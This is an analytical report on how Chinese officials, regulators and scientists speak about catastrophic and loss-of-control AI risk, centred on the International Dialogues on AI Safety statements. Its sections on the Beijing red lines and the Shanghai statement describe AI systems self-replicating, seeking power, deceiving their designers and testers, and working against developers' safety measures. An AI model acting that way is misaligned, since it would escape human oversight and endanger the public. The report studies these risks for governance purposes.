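# Chinese officials' and scientists' statements on catastrophic and loss-of-control AI risk

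## Who speaks for China on AI, and how to read what they say

Since about 2020, Chinese scientists, regulators and Communist Party leaders have said increasingly often that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a disaster or escape human control. The early warnings came from computer scientists, in papers and lectures. Government bodies began using some of the same language in 2021, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and China's president, spoke of preventing "loss of control" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In this field, catastrophic risk means the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of vital systems, whether through misuse or through the system's own behaviour. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's effective control. This could lead to a catastrophe, but so could a terrorist's use of an AI system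 that follows instructions.

These statements bear on a common argument in American policy debates, that AI will be safer if Western companies stay well ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, makes this argument in full in its policy paper *2028* (2026). It says a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate, while a large American lead would give the United States more influence over safety in China. It grants that a growing number of Chinese researchers worry about AI safety, but says the worry has not produced safety practices on a par with those of American labs. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that he is not convinced a large US lead produces safer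 outcomes. People who make this argument often assume that Chinese developers and leaders care less about extreme risks than their Western counterparts do. The main evidence for and against that assumption is what Chinese developers and leaders say in public.

### The speakers

No single body speaks for China on AI. The Politburo, a group of about two dozen people, leads the Party, and its seven-member Standing Committee holds the most power. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 guide to the agencies on both sides of the US-China AI talks, highlights two Standing Committee members below Xi. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the Party commission above the internet regulator, so the regulator's warnings are likely to reach the leadership quickly. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, oversees innovation policy and helps coordinate state AI and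 semiconductor programmes. Xi may therefore learn of AI's dangers and of plans for its growth largely through different people.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of the internet, data and AI. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, traces the CAC's origins to the Party's propaganda system and places it under the Party's Central Committee, outside the ordinary cabinet structure. Its director is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. The CAC can make what it says binding on companies, which must file their generative AI services with it before a public launch. It also explains its decisions less than ordinary ministries do. When it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi $1.2 billion in 2022, it withheld the full decision on national security grounds.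 The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, works under the CAC's guidance. It publishes technical standards and a non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, which Asia Society calls the closest thing China has to an official classification of risks from the most advanced models.

Several ministries have their own stake in AI policy. The foreign ministry presents China's position to other governments, but Asia Society judges that it lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the agencies that manage AI at home. The ministry led the Chinese side at the AI talks with the United States in Geneva in May 2024. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* notes that the delegation's leaders were diplomats, not technical experts, and reports that critics think Beijing uses such meetings as cover for complaints about export controls. The industry ministry (MIIT)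 makes industrial policy and technical standards, so its statements on safety come from an agency whose main job is to promote growth.

The Ministry of State Security, China's powerful civilian intelligence service, now also addresses the public on AI. In March 2026 it issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a guide to the popular AI agent OpenClaw, and warned that the program could spread misinformation. The manual's title drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, which links Chinese and Western safety researchers. The manual dealt with the faults of a product already in use and did not discuss catastrophic risk.

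State think tanks have more expertise than power. The best known in this field is CAICT, under the industry ministry, which evaluates AI models and gathers safety pledges from companies. A think tank's report may show what officials are reading, but it doesn't commit any ministry to anything. Its emphasis matters as much as its topics, so quoting its mention of a risk without the priority it gives that risk can mislead. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities) might escape control. The think tank ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term.

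Scientists who advise the state are the speakers whose ties to official views are hardest to judge. Sheehan (2024) writes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that academics in China often have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers, because they tend to fill the government's advisory bodies, while business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, is perhaps the country's most respected computer scientist. Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, chairs the national expert committee on AI governance and has lectured to the Politburo three times. Both backed the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The association is a network of existing institutions and does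 not itself test models. None of its leading figures has formal authority to negotiate for the government. When Yao or Xue gives a warning, senior officials have probably heard the concern, but they may not share it.

Asia Society uses the term "expertise-authority gap" for the general problem that the people who can evaluate advanced models seldom have power over them, while the agencies with power lack specialists. It finds the same gap in Washington.

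### How the Party makes and publishes its statements

Much of what outsiders know about the leadership's view of AI comes from Politburo study sessions, meetings of about two hours at which an expert usually lectures and Xi then speaks. According to an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, Party functionaries choose the lecturer and shape the text to fit the leader's priorities. The contributor says this process took one professor more than three months and can involve three dress rehearsals. *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (East Asian Institute, 2021) says that under Xi the sessions were becoming more a venue for "policy signalling or political charade" than for genuine learning.

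The public at first sees only a summary of Xi's remarks, usually through the state news agency, though a speech sometimes appears later in *Qiushi*, the Party's leading journal. Xinhua's *Xi's speech at Political Bureau study session to be published* (2023), for example, announced in mid-May the publication of a speech Xi had given on 30 March. Readers of a summary learn the position the leadership wants officials to know, but not what Politburo members asked or disputed. These positions can influence policy. In 2021, the industry ministry quoted a 2019 study session in its guidance on blockchain.

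Officials also speak in set phrases, known as *tifa* (提法). China Media Project's *Watchwords* (2012), by the journalist Qian Gang, describes them as phrases that the Party always uses deliberately. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025) explains that leaders debate a phrase in internal channels. After they reach at least an ostensible consensus, the propaganda system publishes it, and lower officials repeat it word for word to show loyalty. A listener therefore learns almost nothing about a vice minister's own fears when the vice minister recites the approved words on AI safety. New wording from top leaders is better evidence, because the Party treats a changed phrase as a changed assessment. Wang warns, though, against reading much into how often a word occurs in a single speech. Many of these phrases also combine competing aims. The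 "integrated approach to development and security", for example, lets leaders favour growth or caution without changing the wording.

After a big decision, Party media publish commentary meant to clarify it. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of Party leaders that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for a system to oversee AI safety. The official explainer mentioned AI's effects on employment, privacy and "norms of international relations". An op-ed in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, then called for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models. Sheehan found that the two texts gave a mixed picture.

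English translations can also change how a statement reads. In the official translation, the plenum called on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more direct translation is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds much closer to law. In April 2025 Xi described AI as a potential "international public good", and Xinhua's English report changed "international" to "global". The ChinaTalk contributor thought the difference was meaningful, because "global" implies a benefit to the whole world, while "international" leaves room for deals with chosen partners.

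### Safety, security and control

The word *anquan* (安全) causes the most trouble because it means both "safety" and "security". It can cover harm to an AI system's users, cyberattacks, threats to the state or forbidden political opinions. Some translators keep the ambiguity by writing "safety/security", as Jeffrey Ding does in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

A standard that the CAC released in 2025 lists 31 main *anquan* risks of generative AI, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Alex Colville of the China Media Project uses the standard to show how political the term can be, and to caution Western researchers who believe that Chinese and foreign ideas of AI safety are converging. The standard is strong evidence of what Chinese companies must do, but weaker evidence of what a Chinese scientist means by *anquan* when discussing runaway AI.

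*Shikong* (失控), "loss of control", is also used for risks other than an AI system escaping human control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes a warning in TC260's framework about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. That warning is about terrorists obtaining information from an AI system, which may be doing exactly what its user asks.

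*Kekong* (可控), "controllable", is the most open to interpretation of the three words. For years senior leaders have repeated that China must ensure AI is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". An engineer might take this to mean that people can predict what a system will do and stop it if it goes wrong. The science ministry's expert committee on AI governance wrote something close to that in 2021, when it asked developers to "ensure that AI is always under human control". A censor could read the same phrase as a demand that the system produce nothing that threatens the Party.

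To procurement officials, "controllable" has long meant free of foreign technology. The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017) traces the related slogan "secure and controllable" through the years when Beijing feared that American equipment left its networks open to spying. Banking rules of September 2014 required some products to use Chinese-owned intellectual property and have a "controllable" supply chain, and made suppliers file their source code with the regulator. China suspended the rules in 2015 after American objections, but the slogan remained in use. Brookings' *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (2021) reports that industry ministry leaders argued that foreign networks tend not to be "controllable" and that China must build its own.

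Context usually shows which of these readings is meant. The issuing body and the harms listed nearby both help, but the proposed remedy is the best clue. A call for emergency shut-off mechanisms points to human control of the machine. Test questions about Taiwan's status point to political control, and a preference for domestic suppliers points to independence from foreign technology. Sheehan concluded that the context of the leaders' stock phrase suggested national security and sovereign control over AI more than the technical safety of the systems.

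Sheehan used the same method to reach a different view of the Third Plenum's clause. The clause appears in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, while the plenum dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. He inferred that the leaders were thinking of large-scale threats to the public, though it remained unclear which ones. Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* also notes that the meeting grouped AI safety with biological security and natural disasters.

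Chinese warnings about losing control of AI can sometimes be both politically motivated and sincere. Sheehan and Singer describe one of the Party's fears as AI that escapes "human—and therefore the party's—control". A party that intends to stay in charge of everything has its own reasons to fear AI that nobody controls.

### Weighing a statement

Four questions bring most of these difficulties into the open:

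- Which risk does the speaker name? "AI safety" alone could mean anything from censorship to extinction.
- Who is speaking, and with what authority over companies or ministries?
- Who is the audience? Words for foreign governments may be diplomacy, while instructions to Chinese officials are more likely to shape rules.
- What does the statement commit the speaker to do, and what would follow if the speaker did nothing?

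The intended audience is not always obvious. Sheehan and Singer considered whether the 2025 version of TC260's framework was mainly for foreign or Chinese readers. It had an official English translation and referred to China's diplomatic initiatives, which suggested foreign readers. But TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, not at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, and the previous version had already led to Chinese technical standards. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the main audience was domestic, which makes the text better evidence of what Chinese policymakers think.

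Answering the question about commitment requires a distinction that economists and political scientists draw between cheap talk and costly signals. Cheap talk is a statement that carries no extra penalty for an insincere speaker, while a costly signal is an act or statement that would carry a heavy one. China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed at a British summit on AI safety in 2023, was close to cheap talk because, as Sheehan observes, the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and China had other reasons to attend, including a fear of exclusion from international rule-making.

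The CAC's controls on political content, by contrast, burden an industry that the state badly wants to grow. The CAC's 2025 standard asks developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. The Party clearly means what it says about content. A comparable signal about extreme risk would be a rule that delays the release of a dangerous model, or an institution with the power to enforce such a rule. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* applies a similar test to Xi's 2026 speech, asking whether it would lead to more technical safety research or to tighter regulation of the industry.

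A phrase from Xi that every official must repeat is harder to abandon than a line in a joint communiqué, but even statements that are easy to abandon can be sincere. Leaders may also be undecided. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, recorded in May 2026, Sheehan said that, at least until that spring, the Chinese government had put AI safety on its agenda without deciding what it thought about it. If he was right, earnest statements with little action behind them are roughly what one would expect, and the lack of hard-to-reverse commitments does not by itself prove bad faith.

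## The International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023 to 2026

Some of the plainest Chinese warnings about loss of control appear in statements that Chinese scientists signed with foreign colleagues. At each of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), senior Chinese and Western scientists meet for a few days and issue a joint statement. Four people convened the first dialogue: Andrew Yao; Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese search company Baidu; Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI; and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The fifth dialogue took place in April 2026.

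### Oxford, October 2023

The scientists first met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, dates the meeting to 18–20 October. The statement followed on 31 October. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley, gives the text in English and Chinese.

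The signatories warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also saw "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether", and believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity" in the coming decades. The Chinese version uses "will" (将) instead of "may" for the existential risk. It also refers to systems escaping "human control" (人类的控制), which avoids the ambiguity of *shikong*.

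The statement is addressed to governments, especially those of the leading AI nations, and to developers. Its signatories wanted governments to register all models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits. They also proposed red lines that no AI system may cross. Operators would have to immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with every copy of it. The signatories wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and government agencies to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

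Four of the 19 signatories worked in China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zhang HongJiang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a research institute.

### Beijing, March 2024

The second meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024, had a much larger Chinese presence, with 13 of the 24 signatories based in China. They included the chief executive of a leading AI company, Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI. The signatories wrote that misuse and loss of control could bring catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes". They recalled that scientists and governments had worked together to avoid nuclear war, and proposed five red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets them out as follows:

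- Autonomous replication or improvement: an AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. Building a new system of similar or greater ability also counts.
- Power seeking: an AI system should not act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- Assisting weapon development: an AI system should not substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
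- Cyberattacks: an AI system should not be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- Deception: an AI system should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

A model could cross the lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception before it had harmed anybody, because those lines concern a system's capabilities, while the line on power seeking concerns its behaviour. Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" would need definitions before a regulator could use them. The signatories recognised this and asked for tests to make the lines usable before any system was likely to cross them, and the burden of proof would fall on developers.

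Most of the enforcement plan is addressed to governments, which would immediately start registering models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability. International auditors would then judge whether each country's rules met a global standard, and access to world markets would depend on the result. The signatories also repeated the Oxford request that developers and government funders devote a third of their AI research spending to safety.

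### Venice, September 2024

At the third meeting, from 5 to 8 September 2024, the scientists shifted their focus to institutions. They warned that "loss of human control or malicious use" of advanced AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity. They mainly asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three proposals.

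Under the proposal on emergency preparedness, each country would have an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together to agree on model registration, incident reports, contingency plans and "tripwires", or warning signs that trigger a response.

The proposal on safety assurance relies on early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to a red line. A developer whose model crossed a threshold would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists that the design is safe. Outside auditors would examine the developer's staff, systems and records, and monitoring would continue after release. States could also forbid further training until independent experts had approved the safety case.

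The third proposal was to fund research into verification, so that governments could check what developers, and perhaps other governments, say about their AI. Possible methods include audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips, though in 2024 these were still mostly a research agenda. If they worked, the US and Chinese governments would rely less on guesses about each other's sincerity.

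A writer at Futurism, a technology news site, called the Venice statement "relatively vague" about what the risks are and how they might come about. That is fair to the text by itself, although it refers readers to the Beijing red lines. The amount of funding requested for independent safety research also differs between two versions of the statement. In the version Gardels printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* just after the meeting, the funding would eventually reach a third of AI research and development. In the other, the request is for "a significant fraction".

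### Shanghai, July 2025

The fourth meeting ran from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference (WAIC), China's main annual AI policy event. It focused on deception by AI systems and failures of alignment, the effort to make a system pursue what its designers intend. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, earlier statements had treated such risks as mainly future ones. The Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to work against their developers' safety measures.

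They asked developers to test advanced models for dangerous behaviour and monitor them before and after release. They called on the international community to agree on red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. They also asked scientists and funders to invest in systems that are safe by design, since safeguards added later may fail against a model that deceives its testers.

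Two of the 15 Chinese signatories worked for CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. One of them, Wei Kai, directs its AI institute. Both chair groups in the industry alliance that works with CAICT on companies' safety pledges. Of the known Chinese signatories, these two are the closest to being government officials. Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the meeting. He attended but is not on the list of signatories, though two of his researchers are.

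### London, April 2026

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) carries the whole declaration in both languages. The declaration mainly concerns misuse by "non-state actors", such as terrorists, criminals and lone individuals. The signatories expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and thought some damage was already likely. They considered biological attacks a slower but potentially worse danger, because AI systems were outperforming PhD-level experts on tasks relevant to pathogen design.

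The declaration is addressed to states, "the US and China in particular", and to developers. The signatories wanted governments and developers to set thresholds for cyberattack capabilities that would trigger testing and, if necessary, a delayed release. They asked for a legal compact because they did not think voluntary promises were enough. Delay mattered most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because developers cannot recall them after release. Trusted defenders would get early access to powerful models so they could repair weaknesses first.

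On biology, they asked developers to filter dangerous knowledge out of training data and to restrict the riskiest capabilities to vetted users. They also wanted governments to require companies that synthesise DNA and other nucleic acids to screen their orders.

Loss of control appears only at the end of the London declaration, as one of the "broader set of risks ahead". The proposed remedies had also changed since Beijing, where the scientists had said that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. In London they wrote that some systems could already perform offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks, which is close to the Beijing red line and perhaps over it. They proposed testing, delays and controlled access. They did not ask anyone to shut these systems down, and the declaration does not contain the phrase "red line".

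The new emphasis partly reflects how fast AI's hacking abilities had grown. It was probably also easier to present to governments. Terrorists and criminals threaten both China and the United States, and the two can cooperate against them without first agreeing on whether a future AI might escape control. The definition of "non-state actors" also excludes the two governments' own hackers.

### The Chinese signatories

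The table lists the China-based signatories and their posts, taken mostly from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. For London, it includes only Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, the two Chinese signatories named in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

| Signatory | Post | Statements |
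|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | All five |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Founding dean, Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research | Oxford, Beijing, Shanghai, London; Venice on one of two IDAIS lists |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College and director of the Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
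| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Zeng Yi | Director of an AI ethics and governance centre, Chinese Academy of Sciences; member of a UN advisory body on AI | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
| Zhang HongJiang | Founding chairman, BAAI | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
| Wang Zhongyuan | Director, BAAI | Beijing, Venice |
| Yang Yaodong | Assistant professor, Peking University | Beijing, Venice |
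| Tian Tian | Chief executive, RealAI | Beijing, Shanghai |
| He Tianxing | Assistant professor, Tsinghua | Venice, Shanghai |
| Lu Chaochao | Research scientist, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Venice, Shanghai |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman, BAAI; professor, Peking University | Beijing |
| Zhang Peng | Founder and chief executive, Zhipu AI | Beijing |
| Li Hang | Head of research, ByteDance | Beijing |
| Edward Tian (Tian Suning) | Chairman, China Broadband Capital and AsiaInfo | Beijing |
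| Tang Jie | Chief scientist, Zhipu AI; professor, Tsinghua | Venice |
| Yang Chao | Research scientist, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Venice |
| Wei Kai | Director of the AI institute, CAICT | Shanghai |
| Hu Naying | Senior business executive at the AI institute, CAICT | Shanghai |
| Zhu Yibo | Co-founder, Stepfun | Shanghai |
| Xu Wei | Professor and vice dean, Tsinghua | Shanghai |
| Gao Qiqi | Professor of international relations, Fudan University | Shanghai |
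| Pan Xudong | Associate professor, Fudan University | Shanghai |
| Fu Jie | Research scientist, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai |
| Brian Tse | Chief executive, Concordia AI | Shanghai |

Xue Lan, who chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, has the clearest advisory role of any signatory besides the CAICT staff. About ten days after the London meeting, he also spoke at a public event on existential AI risk at the US Capitol, according to Tsinghua University (2026). Fu Ying has left government, but her career in the foreign ministry makes her a natural intermediary with the ministry.

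Zhang Peng is the only person on the first four lists who was running a leading developer of general-purpose AI models when he signed. Two other signatories had prominent roles at model developers. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, also signed a later open letter, and Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* describes him as the founder of Z.ai, the name Zhipu now uses. Zhu Yibo co-founded Stepfun. Nobody from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek appears on the first four lists, and neither does the head of any leading American AI company. The only signatory from Anthropic is Sam Bowman, a researcher who signed in Venice and Shanghai.

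Zhang's signature committed Zhipu to very little. The Beijing statement asks developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, but nobody has to report what they spend. Judging whether Chinese developers observe limits like the red lines requires evidence of their conduct, which the signatures do not provide.

### Organisers, money and selection

The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, runs the dialogues. It began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, and *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced its independence. IDAIS says the Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs. Much of its known funding comes from American philanthropy. Good Ventures, an American foundation, lists two grants to the Forum totalling $1,167,513, which Open Philanthropy recommended as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial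 Intelligence Forum Institute* records another $450,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and 2026.

The meetings also have local partners, which affects who attends. The partners in Shanghai were the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean. Five of the Chinese signatories there, including Yao, came from these two institutions. BAAI had three signatories in Beijing and two in Venice, but none in Shanghai.

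Participants write the statements during the meetings. In Venice, the scientists based the text on the first day's discussions and presented it to policymakers on the second day. Scientists at the Beijing meeting worked just as quickly. With so little time, the organisers probably bring a draft. English appears to be the main working language, since Tsinghua labels the London declaration's English text the original and the Chinese an official translation. The translation is inexact: where the English has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Small differences in the Chinese wording, including the "will" in the Oxford statement, are therefore weak evidence of what the Chinese signatories think.

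The choice of guests limits what the statements can show about Chinese scientists in general. Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* describes the organisation's purpose as global coordination that "minimizes extreme AI risks". A group with that purpose naturally invites scientists who already take such risks seriously, and those who think the danger is remote have little reason to spend three days drafting a warning. Across the first four meetings, 25 people based in China signed at least once. Their signatures show that the concern exists at the top of Chinese computer science and in several of its best institutions, but not how common it is. A survey of Chinese AI researchers would be much better evidence of that.

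### What signing costs

A signature is better evidence about the person who signed, although a sceptic can reasonably object that signing requires no sacrifice, since none of the statements sets signatories a deadline or a penalty. Signatories who study AI safety would also benefit if a third of research budgets went to the subject, and an invitation to meet Turing Award winners in Venice is attractive in itself.

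Chinese signatories run a political risk that their Western colleagues mostly don't. Most work at universities and institutes that depend on the state. The Beijing statement would make access to world markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules, which would give foreigners a say in how China regulates its own companies. This is hard to reconcile with the government's insistence on sovereign control over AI. The risk is greater because an American non-profit helped produce the statement.

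The risk to Chinese signatories was probably real but modest, and it came more from the proposals for international enforcement than from the warnings. The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London texts contain no criticism of state surveillance or censorship, the subjects most likely to get a Chinese signatory into trouble. Chinese officials also met the scientists in Beijing and Shanghai, so by then the participants had good reason to think the meetings acceptable. A call for AI to stay under human control was hardly dissident, since the science ministry's expert committee had made one in 2021.

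Repeated involvement is stronger evidence of belief than a single signature. Yao helped found the dialogues, signed all five statements and heads an institute that co-hosted one of the meetings. The simplest explanation for two and a half years of such work is that he believes the warnings; politeness would not explain it. The same is probably true of Zhang Ya-Qin. A single signature is equally consistent with sincere but milder concern, because people can sign a consensus text without agreeing with every sentence in it.

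### Official attendance and uptake

Nobody signed for the Chinese government, but officials have repeatedly shown interest. On the second day in Beijing, the scientists met senior officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. This is the organisers' description, and they had an obvious interest in a warm reception. A press report excerpted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* described the officials' presence as a signal of "tacit official endorsement". It is safer to call it tolerance, because officials evidently didn't object to foreigners holding a meeting on this subject in the capital, but they had agreed to nothing.

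The scientists met more senior officials in Shanghai. During the dialogue, Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a Politburo member, met Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had signed the Beijing and Venice statements. Hinton later met a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control at these meetings, but the official summaries do not specify which risks were discussed. Chen had other reasons to welcome the scientists. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) reports that he called AI a strategic priority for the city's development. Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* reports that Yao promoted Shanghai as a world centre for AI safety governance.

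State institutions have also passed the warnings on to Chinese readers. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) includes the warning that misuse or loss of control of AI could be catastrophic for all humanity, and the university published the London declaration in full in 2026. A state university would be very unlikely to publish such material if the authorities considered the subject forbidden.

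The scientists' proposals are harder to find in official policy. The Venice signatories called AI *safety* a global public good, while Premier Li Qiang told the 2025 WAIC that *AI* should be an international one, mainly in the sense of sharing the technology. The common phrase is therefore weak evidence that he borrowed the scientists' idea. WAIC's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) is closer to the London declaration. It warns about frontier AI's potential threats to critical infrastructure and calls for AI to be kept under human control. It appeared three months after the London meeting, but by then officials could have reached the same concerns from the news about AI and hacking.

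The closest match is a technical framework for managing severe AI risks, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025. It is built on red lines and early-warning indicators, and it covers dangers including self-replication, strategic deception, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks, which overlap heavily with the Beijing list. At least one of the laboratory's researchers had signed in Venice, and Concordia's chief executive signed in Shanghai, so ideas could easily have passed from the dialogues to the framework. However, the framework is guidance for developers, and no Chinese company has to follow it.

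## Individual scientists' warnings and China's AI safety association

Several of the scientists at the international dialogues have also warned about AI in their own papers and speeches, where they did not have to agree on the wording with foreign colleagues. The best-known early Chinese warning is a June 2021 paper on the risks of AGI, which Gao Wen and six colleagues published in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Gao, who signed none of the first four joint statements, directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, and sits on several bodies that advise the government on science and technology.

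### Gao Wen and the 2021 paper

In *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* ("Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence", 2021), 刘, 张 and colleagues identified three sources of danger: people may be unable to interpret how a model works, its algorithms and hardware may be unreliable, and it may develop an "autonomous consciousness" that nobody can control. They proposed judging such systems by their abilities, motivations and behaviour. They also wanted researchers to constrain a system's basic values strictly while building it, and to choose its motivations before putting it to use.

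They also considered recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly makes itself more capable until it far surpasses people. Sheehan quotes their conclusion that without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". The team cited two Western books that had popularised this argument, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. An Academy project on AI strategy funded the work. Its title joins *anquan* to "independent and controllable" development, so the project was at least partly about self-reliance.

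In Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, the researcher Karson Elmgren finds the paper muddled. One passage describes evolutionary algorithms as a "feasible route" to giving a machine human values, but the next paragraph calls this extremely difficult and concludes that only copying a whole human brain would work. Elmgren doubts that the team was seriously proposing a research programme. The paper is good evidence that people close to the government knew the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe in 2021 and were willing to publish it, but weaker evidence that they planned to act on it.

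Gao has since sounded less alarmed. At the 2024 World AI Conference he described AGI as a distant possibility. On 2 December 2026 he told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount", and opposed restrictions that hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another". These quotations come from *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small Pakistani technology site that relays a *South China Morning Post* report. Xinhua's article on the forum, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), confirms the date and hosts but quotes only the opening speeches.

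According to Faisal, Gao did support restricting systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives, which are much like those in the 2021 paper. He may therefore still believe in the danger while objecting to limits on research in general. This exception could soon matter, because the panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement.

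### Zeng Yi, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has given foreign audiences some of the starkest warnings. In July 2023 he told the United Nations Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in the short and long term, and that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". In a March 2024 interview he said that a superintelligence might see humans "as humans see ants". On 29 April 2026 he said on a panel with US senator Bernie Sanders that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence from posing catastrophic risk.

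These remarks appear in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements. MIRI is an American research group that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development, so it has a motive to pick the strongest lines. However, there is evidence of Zeng's position outside this collection, since he also signed both of the main open letters of 2023.

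Andrew Yao began mentioning AI safety in public talks around 2020 and did so more often and more urgently from 2023. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said, as quoted in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). He thought the cause might be the nature of the machines or malicious people.

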